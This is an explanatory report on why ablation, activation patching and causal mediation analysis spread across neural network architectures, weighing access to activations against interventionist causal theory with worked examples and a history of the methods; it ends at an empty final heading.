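# Why Ablation and Activation Patching Carried Over Between Neural Network Architectures: Causal Theory or Access to Activations

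## What are these methods, and what are the two explanations for their spread?

Ablation, activation patching and causal mediation analysis are methods for finding out which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher changes something inside the network while it runs and measures how the output responds. Researchers have used these methods on early feed-forward networks, recurrent networks, the transformers on which current chatbots run, and state space models, a newer design that competes with transformers. Few other ways of studying the inside of a network have been used on so many designs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that many of the field's best-known techniques, including those for extracting features and for editing a model's knowledge, were developed around the parts of the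 transformer. Researchers have since applied some of them to other designs, with varying success.

There are two explanations for the wider use of ablation and patching across architectures. The practical explanation is that they require only the ability to record and overwrite the numbers a network computes, and every network computes numbers. The theoretical explanation is that they rest on an account of causation that applies to any system someone can intervene on.

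### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Training sets the constants in those operations, which are called weights. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and they vary with the input while the weights stay the same. The operations are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations from the layer before it. In a feed-forward network, numbers pass once from the first layer to the last. A network's architecture is its design: which operations it has and how they connect.

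A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. For example, a model may receive "computation" as "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). Each token has its own activations in each layer, and at the end of the text the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

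Information also has to move between tokens, since "Tower" means little without "Eiffel" before it, and this is where architectures differ most. A recurrent network reads the tokens one at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each token to the next. A transformer uses attention. For each token, it computes how much weight to give every earlier token and mixes in information from them accordingly. Each layer has several units, called attention heads, that do this in parallel. State space models are a recent kind of recurrent network. Mamba, the example that matters most here, has no attention. It carries information from earlier tokens forward in a state of fixed size and uses each new token to compute what to keep in that state and what to drop.

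Each transformer layer adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, rather than replacing the activations it receives. All later layers read from this sum. If a token starts as the vector h₀ and layer k adds the vector oₖ, then after layer n the stream is h₀ + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ. Mamba also has a residual stream, with its own blocks in place of the transformer's.

### One experiment under several names

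Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain activation patching with a question of geography. The clean input is "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which the right continuation is "Paris". The corrupted input is "The Colosseum is in", to which it is "Rome". The experiment takes three runs of the same model:

1. Run the model on the clean input and store its activations.
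2. Run it on the corrupted input and note the probability of "Paris".
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the one stored from the clean run. Let the rest of the computation proceed as usual, and note the probability of "Paris" once more.

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.50 in the patched run. Copying a single activation raised the probability by 0.48, about 62 per cent of the gap between the two inputs. The prompt still mentions the Colosseum, so the information that raised the probability came through the copied activation. Repeating the patched run for every layer, token or attention head shows which ones matter for this fact.

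Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run is called denoising, because it restores the answer. The opposite procedure, noising, puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much of the answer it destroys.

In an ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution and measures how much the behaviour degrades. Later layers still take an input from that component, so the researcher has to choose a replacement value. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) lists the usual choices: zero, the average over many inputs, or the value from a corrupted input. The last of these is the same operation as noising, so ablation and patching differ only in the replacement value.

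Causal mediation analysis comes from the general study of cause and effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* and explain it with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug acts on a disease directly, but it also gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The aspirin is a mediator because part of the drug's effect on the disease passes through it. Vig and colleagues treat the prompt as the drug, the model's answer as the outcome, and a single neuron or attention head as the aspirin.

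In one of their examples, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent after "The nurse said that". After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5 and 2.4 per cent. This change is the total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man". To find the indirect effect through one neuron, the researchers keep "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". In the invented Eiffel Tower figures, the total effect is the rise from 0.02 to 0.80, and the indirect effect is the rise from 0.02 to 0.50.

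This is effectively the same as patching, and current papers treat the terms as equivalent. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026), a study of a model that handles both speech and writing, gives activation patching as another name for causal mediation analysis. Other names in use are "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention". "Patching" describes something a programmer does to a running program, while "mediation" belongs to a theory of causes, and the two explanations for the methods' spread differ in the same way.

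### What a method has to reach

Whether a method can run on a given network depends on what the researcher can access. Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers about this and made a detailed list of kinds of access. Five kinds of access matter for this report.

| Access | What the researcher can do | Methods that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Send in prompts and see the answers, sometimes with their probabilities | Behavioural tests |
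| Gradients | Compute how a small change in an internal number would change a chosen score | Saliency maps, which mark the influential parts of an input |
| Reading activations | Record activations during a run | Probing |
| Writing activations | Replace activations during a run | Ablation, activation patching |
| Weights | Inspect or alter the constants that training has fixed | Model editing |

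Writers on AI policy often use a coarser scheme. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where an auditor sees only outputs, from grey-box access to some internal information and white-box access to everything. That scheme is too coarse here, because much of the answer depends on the difference between reading an activation and writing one.

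Unlike ablation and patching, probing only needs read access to activations and doesn't disturb the network. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on recorded activations to predict some property, such as whether the person in a sentence is male or female. A successful probe shows that an activation contains the information, but not whether the network uses it. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compared probing with patching on a transformer with 6.9 billion weights. The prompts had the form "John walked because", and the model had to supply "he" or "she". Probes recovered the gender with 100 per cent accuracy from almost every place the researchers tested. Swapping part of an activation between a male and a female prompt switched the pronoun at far fewer places.

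Neither method is possible without access to a model's internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of the leading companies' models often get only black-box access. Only the company can patch activations in those models, no matter how general the theory behind patching is.

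Write access also differs between architectures. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, observe that research on the internals of trained networks shares a common pattern of inserting code between the network's computational steps. Their software divides an experiment into "getters", which take values out of the computation, and "setters", which put values back. Pyvene, Wu and colleagues' software library, has the same two parts. A setter has to act at the right step, but in older libraries it acts whenever the network calls the component. A transformer calls a layer once for a whole prompt, but a recurrent network calls the same component again for every token, so an ordinary setter cannot single out one step. Wu and colleagues report that earlier libraries failed on recurrent and state space models for this reason, and they made pyvene keep track of the steps.

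*MURANO* (2026), which presents a newer tool, notes that the widely used library TransformerLens still requires separate support for each architecture. The practical explanation assumes access to activations, but people had to build that access and, to some extent, rebuild it for each architecture.

### Three grades of portability

Saying that a method "carried over" to a new architecture can mean three things, each stronger than the last, and it is easy to report the strongest with evidence for only the weakest.

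In the weakest sense, a method carries over if it runs on the new network, meaning that a researcher can overwrite an activation and the network still produces an output to measure. Patching and ablation met this standard on Mamba some time ago, and *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) uses both as routine checks.

The claim that the method can isolate the part being studied is stronger. In a transformer, attention gives every pair of tokens its own weight, so a researcher can cut the link between two chosen tokens and leave the other links alone. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, found it hard to cut single links in Mamba, where a token receives information from earlier tokens already blended together. They could write to the relevant activations, but no activation corresponded to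 the one link they wanted to remove.

The strongest claim is that the result supports the same conclusion as it did before. Barez and colleagues describe a case where this is doubtful. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer holds many small sub-networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Patching an activation into a middle layer can change which sub-networks are picked in later layers. The patch runs and alters exactly the activation the researcher intended, but the change in the output now combines the effect of that activation with the effect of the rerouting.

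When ablation and patching are used on a new architecture, only a fairly modest conclusion has to hold there. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) hold that these methods support claims about how an edit changes the output over the prompts tested, but not the claim that the edited part is the only mechanism behind the behaviour, whether in a transformer or any other architecture.

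### The two explanations and what they predict

According to the access explanation, ablation and patching carried over because they only require reading and writing activations, which any architecture allows once someone has written the code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues do not argue for this explanation, but it rests on the common pattern they describe. If it is right, causal vocabulary describes the methods accurately but did not help them spread.

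According to the causal-theory explanation, the methods carried over because they measure quantities defined only in terms of variables, the dependence of one variable on another, and the act of setting a variable from outside. These definitions don't involve attention, layers or tokens, so a researcher working on a new architecture knows in advance what to do and what the result will mean. Vig and colleagues worked on transformers but wrote that "much of the methodology will apply to other architectures as well". Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) expect the framework in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* to fit recurrent and state space models "with minor modifications". Their main exception is the attention head, which those models do not have.

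The causal-theory explanation has two versions. The historical version is that researchers took the methods to new architectures because they had the theory in mind. The justifying version is that the methods give sound results on new architectures because the theory's conditions hold there, whether or not anyone was thinking of them. People can use a method for decades before someone explains why it works, so evidence about who cited what is relevant only to the historical version.

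The access and causal-theory explanations give different predictions on four points. One concerns methods that have similar access but make no causal claim, such as probing and steering. Probing reads activations, while steering adds a fixed vector to them to push the output in a wanted direction. Neither is designed to measure what a component contributes to the network's ordinary behaviour. If access explains the spread, both should have carried over about as well as patching, and probing perhaps better, since it only needs to read activations. If causal theory explains it, both may still run on any architecture, but their results should be harder to carry from one architecture to the next, because no general definition fixes what they measure.

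Architectures whose parts are hard to separate offer a sharper test of the two explanations. If the access explanation is right, full write access should be enough, and better code should fix any remaining problems. Causal theory also requires that the researcher can set the chosen variable without changing how the others respond, and that the variable corresponds to the thing being studied. A supporter of the causal-theory explanation should therefore expect isolation to fail in some designs even when every activation can be changed. Such failures would be hard to explain by access alone. They would also count against the stronger causal-theory claim that the methods fit any architecture without modification.

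The order of events can also help distinguish the explanations. If access was enough, people should have started silencing and swapping units as soon as they had networks on their own computers, whether or not they had a theory to cite. The historical version of the causal-theory explanation requires the theory to have come before the methods spread, while the justifying version is compatible with either order.

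Finally, how researchers repair a method when it breaks can also help decide between the two explanations. New hooks and libraries, such as pyvene's way of tracking steps, support the access explanation. The causal-theory explanation gains support if researchers use causal theory to make a better choice of what to hold fixed or what to compare with. For example, Sharma and colleagues distinguished the routes through a Mamba layer by measuring path-specific effects (the part of an effect that travels along a specified set of connections). They took that idea from Pearl through earlier work on transformers.

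### Why they are hard to tell apart

Most of the evidence fits both explanations equally well, because write access is what makes an intervention possible. Wu and colleagues describe an intervention on a network as an in-place change to its activations. In causal theory, an intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and lets the rest of the system respond. In a neural network, these describe the same act. Every architecture on which patching runs gives write access and also fits the theory, so success on one of them doesn't favour either explanation.

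Changing the prompt is a small exception, because it is an intervention that requires nothing beyond the outputs. But it yields only the total effect, which, as Mueller and colleagues note, does not implicate any particular component. A causal claim about the inside of the network still requires write access.

Both explanations may also be right, but about different levels of portability. Access to activations could explain why patching runs on almost every architecture, while causal theory could explain why its results remain meaningful, to the extent that they do.

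A method may also carry over simply because the new architecture resembles the old one. To patch single connections between Mamba's layers, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso took a later layer's input, subtracted an earlier layer's output and added the corrupted version of that output. This works because Mamba, like transformers, has a residual stream, which is a sum. Neither explanation accounts for this coincidence. Recurrent networks from before the transformer mostly lack such a sum across their layers, so their history is a better test of the explanations than Mamba's alone.

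## What does interventionist causal theory add?

Write access lets a researcher overwrite an activation and see whether the output changes. To conclude that the activation is a cause of the output, the researcher also needs an account of what causes are and which changes are evidence of them. Interventionist theory provides that account, including the conditions a proper intervention must meet and exact definitions of the effects to measure.

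### Causes as means of changing things

On the interventionist account, which the philosopher James Woodward worked out in detail, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. Most of the difficulty is in defining "the right way", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates with a barometer. Changes in air pressure move the needle and also bring storms, so the needle predicts storms well. Moving the needle by hand doesn't bring a storm, so the needle is not a cause. But if an experimenter lowers the needle only when the air pressure falls, storms will follow even though the needle doesn't cause them. Giving patients a placebo can mislead in another way, because being treated may help them recover even though the drug itself has no effect.

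Woodward's conditions rule out both mistakes. Suppose someone makes an intervention I on X to find out whether X causes Y. The intervention must meet four conditions:

- **M1:** I alone determines the value of X, and the usual causes of X no longer affect it.
- **M2:** I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as the placebo effect does.
- **M3:** Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X, as air pressure does when the experimenter watches it.
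- **M4:** I leaves all other causes of Y as they were, except those on the path from X to Y.

In given circumstances, the effect of changing X from one value to another is the value Y takes under the second setting minus the value it takes under the first. An activation's effect is therefore defined only for a specific pair of values and the circumstances in which they are compared.

### Pearl's equations

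Pearl's version of the theory starts from a structural causal model, a set of variables with one equation for each. The equation gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and an error term for everything the model omits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, researchers can use such a model to predict the effects of interventions and determine what would have happened under other conditions. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, so an intervention can disrupt one and leave the rest intact.

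To intervene on X, one replaces the equation for X with X = x and recomputes everything that depends on X. Pearl writes this operation as do(X = x). In the barometer case, a storm is more likely than usual given a low needle, but only as likely as usual given do(needle = low), because the operation cuts the link between air pressure and the needle.

Data without interventions may not show which equations are right. The following example, with numbers added, comes from the encyclopedia's entry on manipulability. In the first model, Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V, where U and V are error terms. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. A second model keeps the equation for Y but uses this new equation for Z. Both models fit any set of observations of X, Y and Z equally well. But if someone sets Y one unit higher, Z rises by three in the first model and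 doesn't change in the second. Similarly, a probe only observes activations, while a patch sets them.

### A network as a causal model with known equations

Anyone who has a neural network's weights has all of its equations, whereas scientists usually have to guess the equations of the systems they study. Mueller and colleagues treat the network's computation graph, which records how each number depends on others, as a complete causal graph. Each activation is a variable, and its equation is the arithmetic that produces it. These equations don't require an error term, because the same input always produces the same activations.

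In a network with one input x, one hidden unit h = 2x and an output y = h + x, an input of 3 gives h = 6 and y = 9. An input of 5 gives h = 10. To patch h from the second run into the first, the researcher replaces the equation h = 2x with h = 10 and keeps the equation for y. The output becomes 10 + 3 = 13. Activation patching on a large language model is the same operation on a much longer list of equations.

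Experiments on networks also avoid what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. A patient who took drug A cannot also have taken drug B in the same circumstances, so nobody can observe the difference between the two drugs in that patient. Medical trials compare groups instead, which yields an average effect. With a network, researchers can run the same prompt under one intervention after another and change nothing else. As Vig and colleagues point out, researchers can therefore obtain both outcomes for a single unit, here a prompt. They can measure the effect for that prompt directly and still average over many prompts. For effects inside the network, this requires write access.

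A researcher can also have all the equations and still not understand the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, remark that in an obvious sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. They still lack an account in terms a person can follow. Mediation analysis and causal abstraction are two ways to turn the full set of equations into a shorter account.

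### Total, direct and indirect effects

In the nurse example, Vig and colleagues summarise the model's answer as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". The ratio is about 0.14 after "The nurse said that" and about 13.1 after "The man said that". The total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" is the proportional change in this ratio:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The researchers use a proportional change because the ratio varies greatly from prompt to prompt.

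In this example, the mediator is one neuron. To measure the indirect effect, researchers keep "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it has when the prompt contains "man". To measure the direct effect, they replace "nurse" with "man" in the prompt and hold the neuron at its "nurse" value. Both effects are measured against the ordinary "nurse" run. The table uses Vig and colleagues' figures for the first two runs and invented ratios for the last two.

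| Word in the prompt | Source of the neuron's value | "he" / "she" | Effect relative to the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | 0.14 | none |
| man | man | 13.1 | total: 92.6 |
| nurse | man | 0.21 (invented) | indirect: 0.21 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.5 |
| man | nurse | 12.6 (invented) | direct: 12.6 / 0.14 − 1 = 89 |

In this example, the neuron alone raises the ratio by half, while the routes that bypass it account for most of the total effect. The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total, because a neuron's influence can depend on what else has changed.

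Vig and colleagues ran the experiment on 2,873 prompts, made by putting 169 professions into 17 sentence templates. The average total effect was about 112 for the small version of GPT-2, a transformer language model from 2019, and 0.12 for a network of the same design with random weights, so the bias came from training and not from the architecture. On a separate set of prompts, they measured indirect effects through attention heads and found that changing 10 of the model's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

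### From a component to an algorithm

An indirect effect measures how much of a change passes through a component, but not what the component computes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) develops a test for that and introduces it with the example of a network that adds three numbers.

Suppose the network receives x, y and z and correctly outputs their sum. It might first add x and y, and then add z to the result. The hypothesis is that a particular place in the network, L₁, holds the intermediate sum x + y, and that another place, L₂, holds z. The test of L₁ goes as follows:

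1. Give the algorithm the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Its intermediate sum is 3 and its output is 6.
2. Give it 4, 5 and 6. Its intermediate sum is now 9.
3. Return to 1, 2 and 3, but set the intermediate sum to 9. The algorithm adds the original third number and outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Do the same with the network. Run it on 4, 5 and 6 and store the activation at L₁. Then run it on 1, 2 and 3 with the stored activation at L₁.
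5. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

The fourth step, the interchange intervention, is identical to an activation patch. Unlike in an ordinary patching experiment, the researcher has worked out beforehand exactly what the output should be. An output of 6 would mean that the network does not use what differs at L₁ between the two runs. An output of 15 would suggest that L₁ already holds the sum of all three numbers.

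One successful swap does not establish that L₁ holds x + y. Each number in the second input is three higher than its counterpart in the first, so the network would also output 12 if L₁ held x + z or y + z. Taking the activation from a run on 4, 5 and 9 distinguishes these cases, because the output is then 12 if L₁ holds x + y and 15 if it holds either of the other two sums. Geiger and Lu's test therefore requires the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. With single digits there are 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million ordered pairs. If L₂ passes the corresponding test for z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that every intervention on the algorithm's variables has a matching intervention on the network with the same result. A probe could not establish this, because L₁ might contain traces of z that the network never uses there.

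Large networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly, and researchers cannot test every pair of inputs. They therefore treat causal abstraction as a matter of degree and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and Lu's team applied the method to a transformer and a recurrent network in the same study.

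### The case for the causal-theory explanation

None of these definitions refers to attention, layers or tokens, so the indirect effect of an attention head in a transformer is the same kind of quantity as the indirect effect of a hidden state in a recurrent network. Access to activations explains why the patch can be run on the recurrent network, but not why the result has a definite meaning there.

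The theory also covers more than neural networks. Geiger and Ibeling's team define a causal model as a set of variables, the values each can take, and a function that determines each variable from the others. They apply this definition to bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbouring items and swapping those in the wrong order. Their model handles lists of any length, so it has infinitely many variables, and it has no weights. They note that researchers have also used causal abstraction to study weather patterns and human brains. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, draw a parallel with neuroscience, where researchers block specific receptors, switch neurons on with light, or remove a gene to see what each contributes. If the same reasoning works for brains and sorting procedures, it should in principle still work when the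 architecture changes from transformers to state space models.

Probes are also independent of architecture, which weakens this argument. A probe can take any list of numbers as input, so its definition doesn't mention attention or layers. The advantage of causal methods is that their definitions also determine what a result implies about the network's behaviour.

The framework also covers a wide range of methods. Geiger and Ibeling's team fit steering into it, along with LIME, a method that approximates a model's behaviour using only its inputs and outputs. If all of these count as causal analysis, having a causal interpretation cannot explain why some methods spread and others did not. The causal-theory explanation needs the narrower claim that patching and ablation measure a component's contribution to what the network ordinarily does. That claim depends on whether a patch is a proper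 intervention.

### Does a patch meet Woodward's conditions?

In the Eiffel Tower experiment, let X be the activation at the chosen place, Y the probability of "Paris", and I the intervention that overwrites X with the stored value.

The patch meets M1, because the overwritten activation no longer depends on the prompt in the current run. Steering does not meet M1, because adding a vector to an activation leaves the activation's usual causes in place. This makes steering a "soft" intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an experiment in which people receive random amounts of extra income on top of their other earnings. Soft interventions can also reveal causes, but they do not fix the variable at a chosen value.

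M2 and M4 hold as long as the code changes only the intended activation, because the network computes everything that does not depend on that activation from the unchanged prompt. The older libraries that could not single out one step of a recurrent network did not meet this condition. They overwrote a component at every token, which changed many causes of the output at once, so the experiment no longer isolated the one under study. Wu and colleagues fixed the problem with better code, but explaining why the old result was misleading requires something like M4.

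M3 is less straightforward because researchers usually choose the second prompt to match the first. Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man" but "doctor" with "woman", so the original prompt influenced which value they patched in. The original prompt also affects the output by other routes, so M3 is violated across the whole set of prompts. The violation does no harm in practice because each effect is a comparison between two runs on the same original prompt, and the prompt's other influences are the same in both.

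So a correctly coded patch is a proper intervention on an activation, or close enough for the purpose. But researchers usually want to know something else, such as whether the model's information about the landmark's location causes it to answer "Paris". A whole layer's activation may hold that information along with much else that differs between the two prompts, such as the word "Tower", and the patch copies all of it. If the answer changes because of the other content, the experiment violates M2 with respect to location, just as a placebo effect violates it with respect to a drug. Mueller and colleagues warn that whole layers encode many features and that intervening on them often has side effects.

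There may be no agreed way to change some proposed causes. The encyclopedia describes cases in which manipulating the cause could mean several things, each with different results. "Changing the gender information" in an activation is such a case, because it could mean replacing one neuron, a group of neurons, or some weighted combination of all of them.

Even a proper intervention can fail to reveal a cause. In an example from genetics, one group of genes produces a trait, but a second group becomes active and produces the same trait if the first stops working. Disabling the first group then seems to have no effect. Mueller and colleagues report that attention heads can behave similarly, with some compensating when a researcher ablates others. This doesn't violate M4, because the compensation results from the ablation and so lies on the path from X to Y. A geneticist can address the problem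 by holding the second group inactive while varying the first, and a researcher can likewise fix one component of a network while patching another. This requires a second intervention but no new kind of access, and the reason for doing it comes from causal theory.

### What the theory leaves open

Researchers have to choose the mediator, the contrasting input and the output to measure before they can compute an effect. Woodward's conditions and Pearl's equations apply equally well to many such choices.

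The choice of mediator can change where an effect seems to be. When Vig and colleagues intervened on attention heads, the largest effects were in the middle layers. When they intervened on neurons, the largest effects were in the word embeddings (the network's initial representations of words) and the first layer after them. The two experiments used different prompts, so the mediator may not explain the whole difference, but both results are valid indirect effects. Researchers can test single neurons one by one, but a vector of n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets and infinitely many weighted combinations. Geiger, Ibeling and their colleagues deliberately leave the unit of analysis open and treat each proposed division of a network into parts as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

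Causal abstraction gives some guidance that Woodward's conditions do not about which contrasting input to use. Setting an activation to zero can meet all four conditions. But if no input ever produces a zero there, the zero may not correspond to any value of the algorithm's variable. In the addition example, it would not stand for any particular sum. This is a reason to patch in values from real inputs, but it doesn't determine which inputs to use. The run on 4, 5 and 6 showed that a real input can still fail to separate two hypotheses.

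Definitions of the indirect effect also differ in which run they start from. Vig and colleagues start with "nurse" and give the neuron its "man" value. The definition in *Causal Abstraction* starts from the changed input and restores the mediator's original value. In the invented figures above, the first procedure raises the ratio by 50 per cent, from 0.14 to 0.21, while the second lowers it by about 4 per cent, from 13.1 to 12.6. A researcher could therefore call the same neuron important or negligible, depending on the starting run.

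Vig and colleagues also consider a simpler measure of the output. They rescale the probabilities of "he" and "she" to add up to one and subtract the second from the first. Changing "nurse" to "man" shifts this measure by about 1.6 out of a possible 2, whereas the ratio gave 92.6. They found that their conclusions held under both kinds of measure. The results changed more when they replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The average total effect in the small GPT-2 model was then 7.5, compared with about 112 for the gendered version.

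## Did the methods spread before anyone tied them to causal theory?

Ablation spread before anyone tied it to causal theory, but activation patching did not. For more than thirty years, researchers disabled parts of feed-forward networks, recurrent networks and transformers, and the reasons they gave were usually unrelated to causal theory. Researchers introduced patching in 2020 and described it in causal terms from the start. The historical version of the causal-theory explanation, in which the theory motivated researchers to use these methods, therefore fails for ablation but is more plausible for patching.

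### Trimming networks and damaging them

One of the earliest ablations dates from 1986. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, describe how Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski trained a small network to produce the meanings of 20 three-letter words and then removed its 20 intermediate units one at a time. After the removals, 1.4 per cent of the answers were wrong, and 59 per cent of those were the exact meaning of another word. In the same year, David Rumelhart and colleagues published the backpropagation algorithm, which, according to Mueller and colleagues, made large-scale research on training multi-layer networks possible. Researchers therefore began removing units almost as soon as trained networks were available, as the access explanation predicts.

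In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, turned deletion into a measurement. They gave each unit i in a feed-forward network a multiplier αᵢ on its output. At αᵢ = 1 the unit works normally, and at αᵢ = 0 it has no influence on the rest of the network. If E is the network's error on its training examples, the unit's relevance is the error without it minus the error with it:

relevance of unit i = E(αᵢ = 0) − E(αᵢ = 1)

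Directly measuring how much the error rises when each unit is removed was slow, because it takes a full pass through the training examples for every unit. Mozer and Smolensky therefore estimated the rise from the slope of the error at αᵢ = 1, where αᵢ scales the unit's output and setting it to 0 removes the unit. If the error changed linearly between αᵢ = 1 and αᵢ = 0, removing the unit would raise it by exactly −∂E/∂αᵢ. A procedure much like backpropagation computes this slope for all units at once, without removing any.

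They tested the measure on a network with four inputs, whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The first input was enough to solve the task, but training gave the inputs connection strengths of 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, roughly in line with the correlations. The first input had a relevance of 5.36, and the other three scored close to zero. Someone who read only the connection strengths would have concluded that the second input mattered.

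A second test showed that a unit's estimated relevance could depend on the measure of error. One hidden unit handled a general rule that covered 15 cases, and another handled a single exception. With absolute error, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, they were 0.029 and 0.033, which made the exception unit look slightly more important. This happened because the slope of squared error shrinks as the output approaches the right answer, and the network had learned the 15 ordinary cases better than the exception.

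Mozer and Smolensky wanted smaller networks that learned faster, generalised better and followed rules a person could state. They cited other work on neural networks and learning, but no theory of causation. The philosopher David Lewis had already published a counterfactual account of causes in 1973, but the definitions of direct and indirect effects that Vig and colleagues later used date only from 1992.

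In work published in 1991, Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a recurrent network for a different purpose, to explain deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. Patients may read "river" as "ocean", and most also confuse words that look alike. According to Plaut and Shallice, the network had 28 units for letters, 40 intermediate units and 68 units for features of meaning, such as "has legs". Another 60 units exchanged signals with the meaning units, pulling an imprecise meaning towards that of a known word.

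Hinton and Shallice trained the network on 40 words. They removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights, and repeated each kind of damage ten times. If the damaged network produced a meaning close enough to a word's meaning, they counted that word as its answer. For "cat", the answer "cot" was a visual error, "dog" a semantic error and "rat" both. Damage at almost every location produced all three kinds of error more often than chance. Damage near the letters tended to cause more visual errors, and damage near the meanings more semantic ones.

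Researchers judged damaged networks by how closely their behavior resembled that of patients. Plaut and Shallice called removing units and connections a "relatively atheoretical" way to model brain damage, because other kinds of computer model needed more specific assumptions about what damage does to each component.

This use of ablation also crossed architectures. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) surveys models of disorders of language, recognition and action, built with both feed-forward and recurrent networks. Researchers had damaged these networks in five ways, including removing units and adding noise to activations, and most had assumed that the choice made no difference. In a recurrent model of everyday action sequences, Guest and colleagues found that every form of damage except scaling down the weights had equivalent effects.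 In a model of knowledge about animals and objects, however, the kind of damage could change which items became hardest to name, depending on statistical properties of the training examples. Researchers could therefore use ablation on both networks, but they had to check in each one whether the form of damage mattered.

### Recurrent language models and attention heads

Ablation was already a familiar tool by the time recurrent networks were producing fluent text. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed erasing words, hidden units and parts of word representations as a general way to interpret networks, and used the method to compare two kinds of recurrent network. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) listed ablation among the popular approaches to studying how recurrent networks represent syntax.

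Giulianelli and colleagues used a gentler intervention to study how an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps, matches a verb to a distant subject. They trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether the verb should be singular or plural. Then they paused the network just after the subject, shifted its activations slightly to move the probes' predictions towards the right answer, and let it continue. Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on ordinary sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The gain shows that the network uses something the probes had found, although it could not have made this improvement alone, because the researchers supplied the right answer. Giulianelli and colleagues wrote of the "causal role" of these representations but cited no causal theory.

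Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, carried out a true ablation on the same trained network. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and tested it on sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where a noun of the other number stands between subject and verb. Two units stood out:

| Unit set to zero | Subject | Noun in between | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
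|---|---|---|---|---|
| 776 | plural | singular | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| 988 | singular | plural | 87.2% | 54.2% |

Since guessing gives 50 per cent, the network had effectively lost the ability to handle these sentences. Its accuracy on simple sentences was unaffected, which suggested that other units also carried the subject's number over short distances. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such units and removed them together. Accuracy on the simple sentences then fell significantly more than when they removed random groups of the same size. Backup components can hide a cause from a single ablation. Lakretz and colleagues dealt with this problem without drawing on causal theory, and described their approach as "inspired by neuroscience".

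*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) also removed attention heads from a transformer, in this case a translation model. It put a gate on each head in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, then trained the model further with a penalty on open gates to close as many as possible. This removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lowered the model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. The last heads removed were often ones with a recognisable function, such as linking a verb to its subject. This paper cited no causal theory either.

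In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the output of each of a translation model's 96 encoder attention heads to zero in turn, without any further training. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those raised it. To decide which heads to remove together, they put a multiplier on each head and measured how steeply the model's error changed with it. This is Mozer and Smolensky's 1988 estimate, except that it takes absolute values and averages differently. Michel and colleagues related it to research on pruning, which makes networks smaller by removing parts, and cited work going back to 1990. Researchers thus used nearly the same calculation to shrink feed-forward networks and, three decades later, transformers.

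### When researchers began to cite the theory

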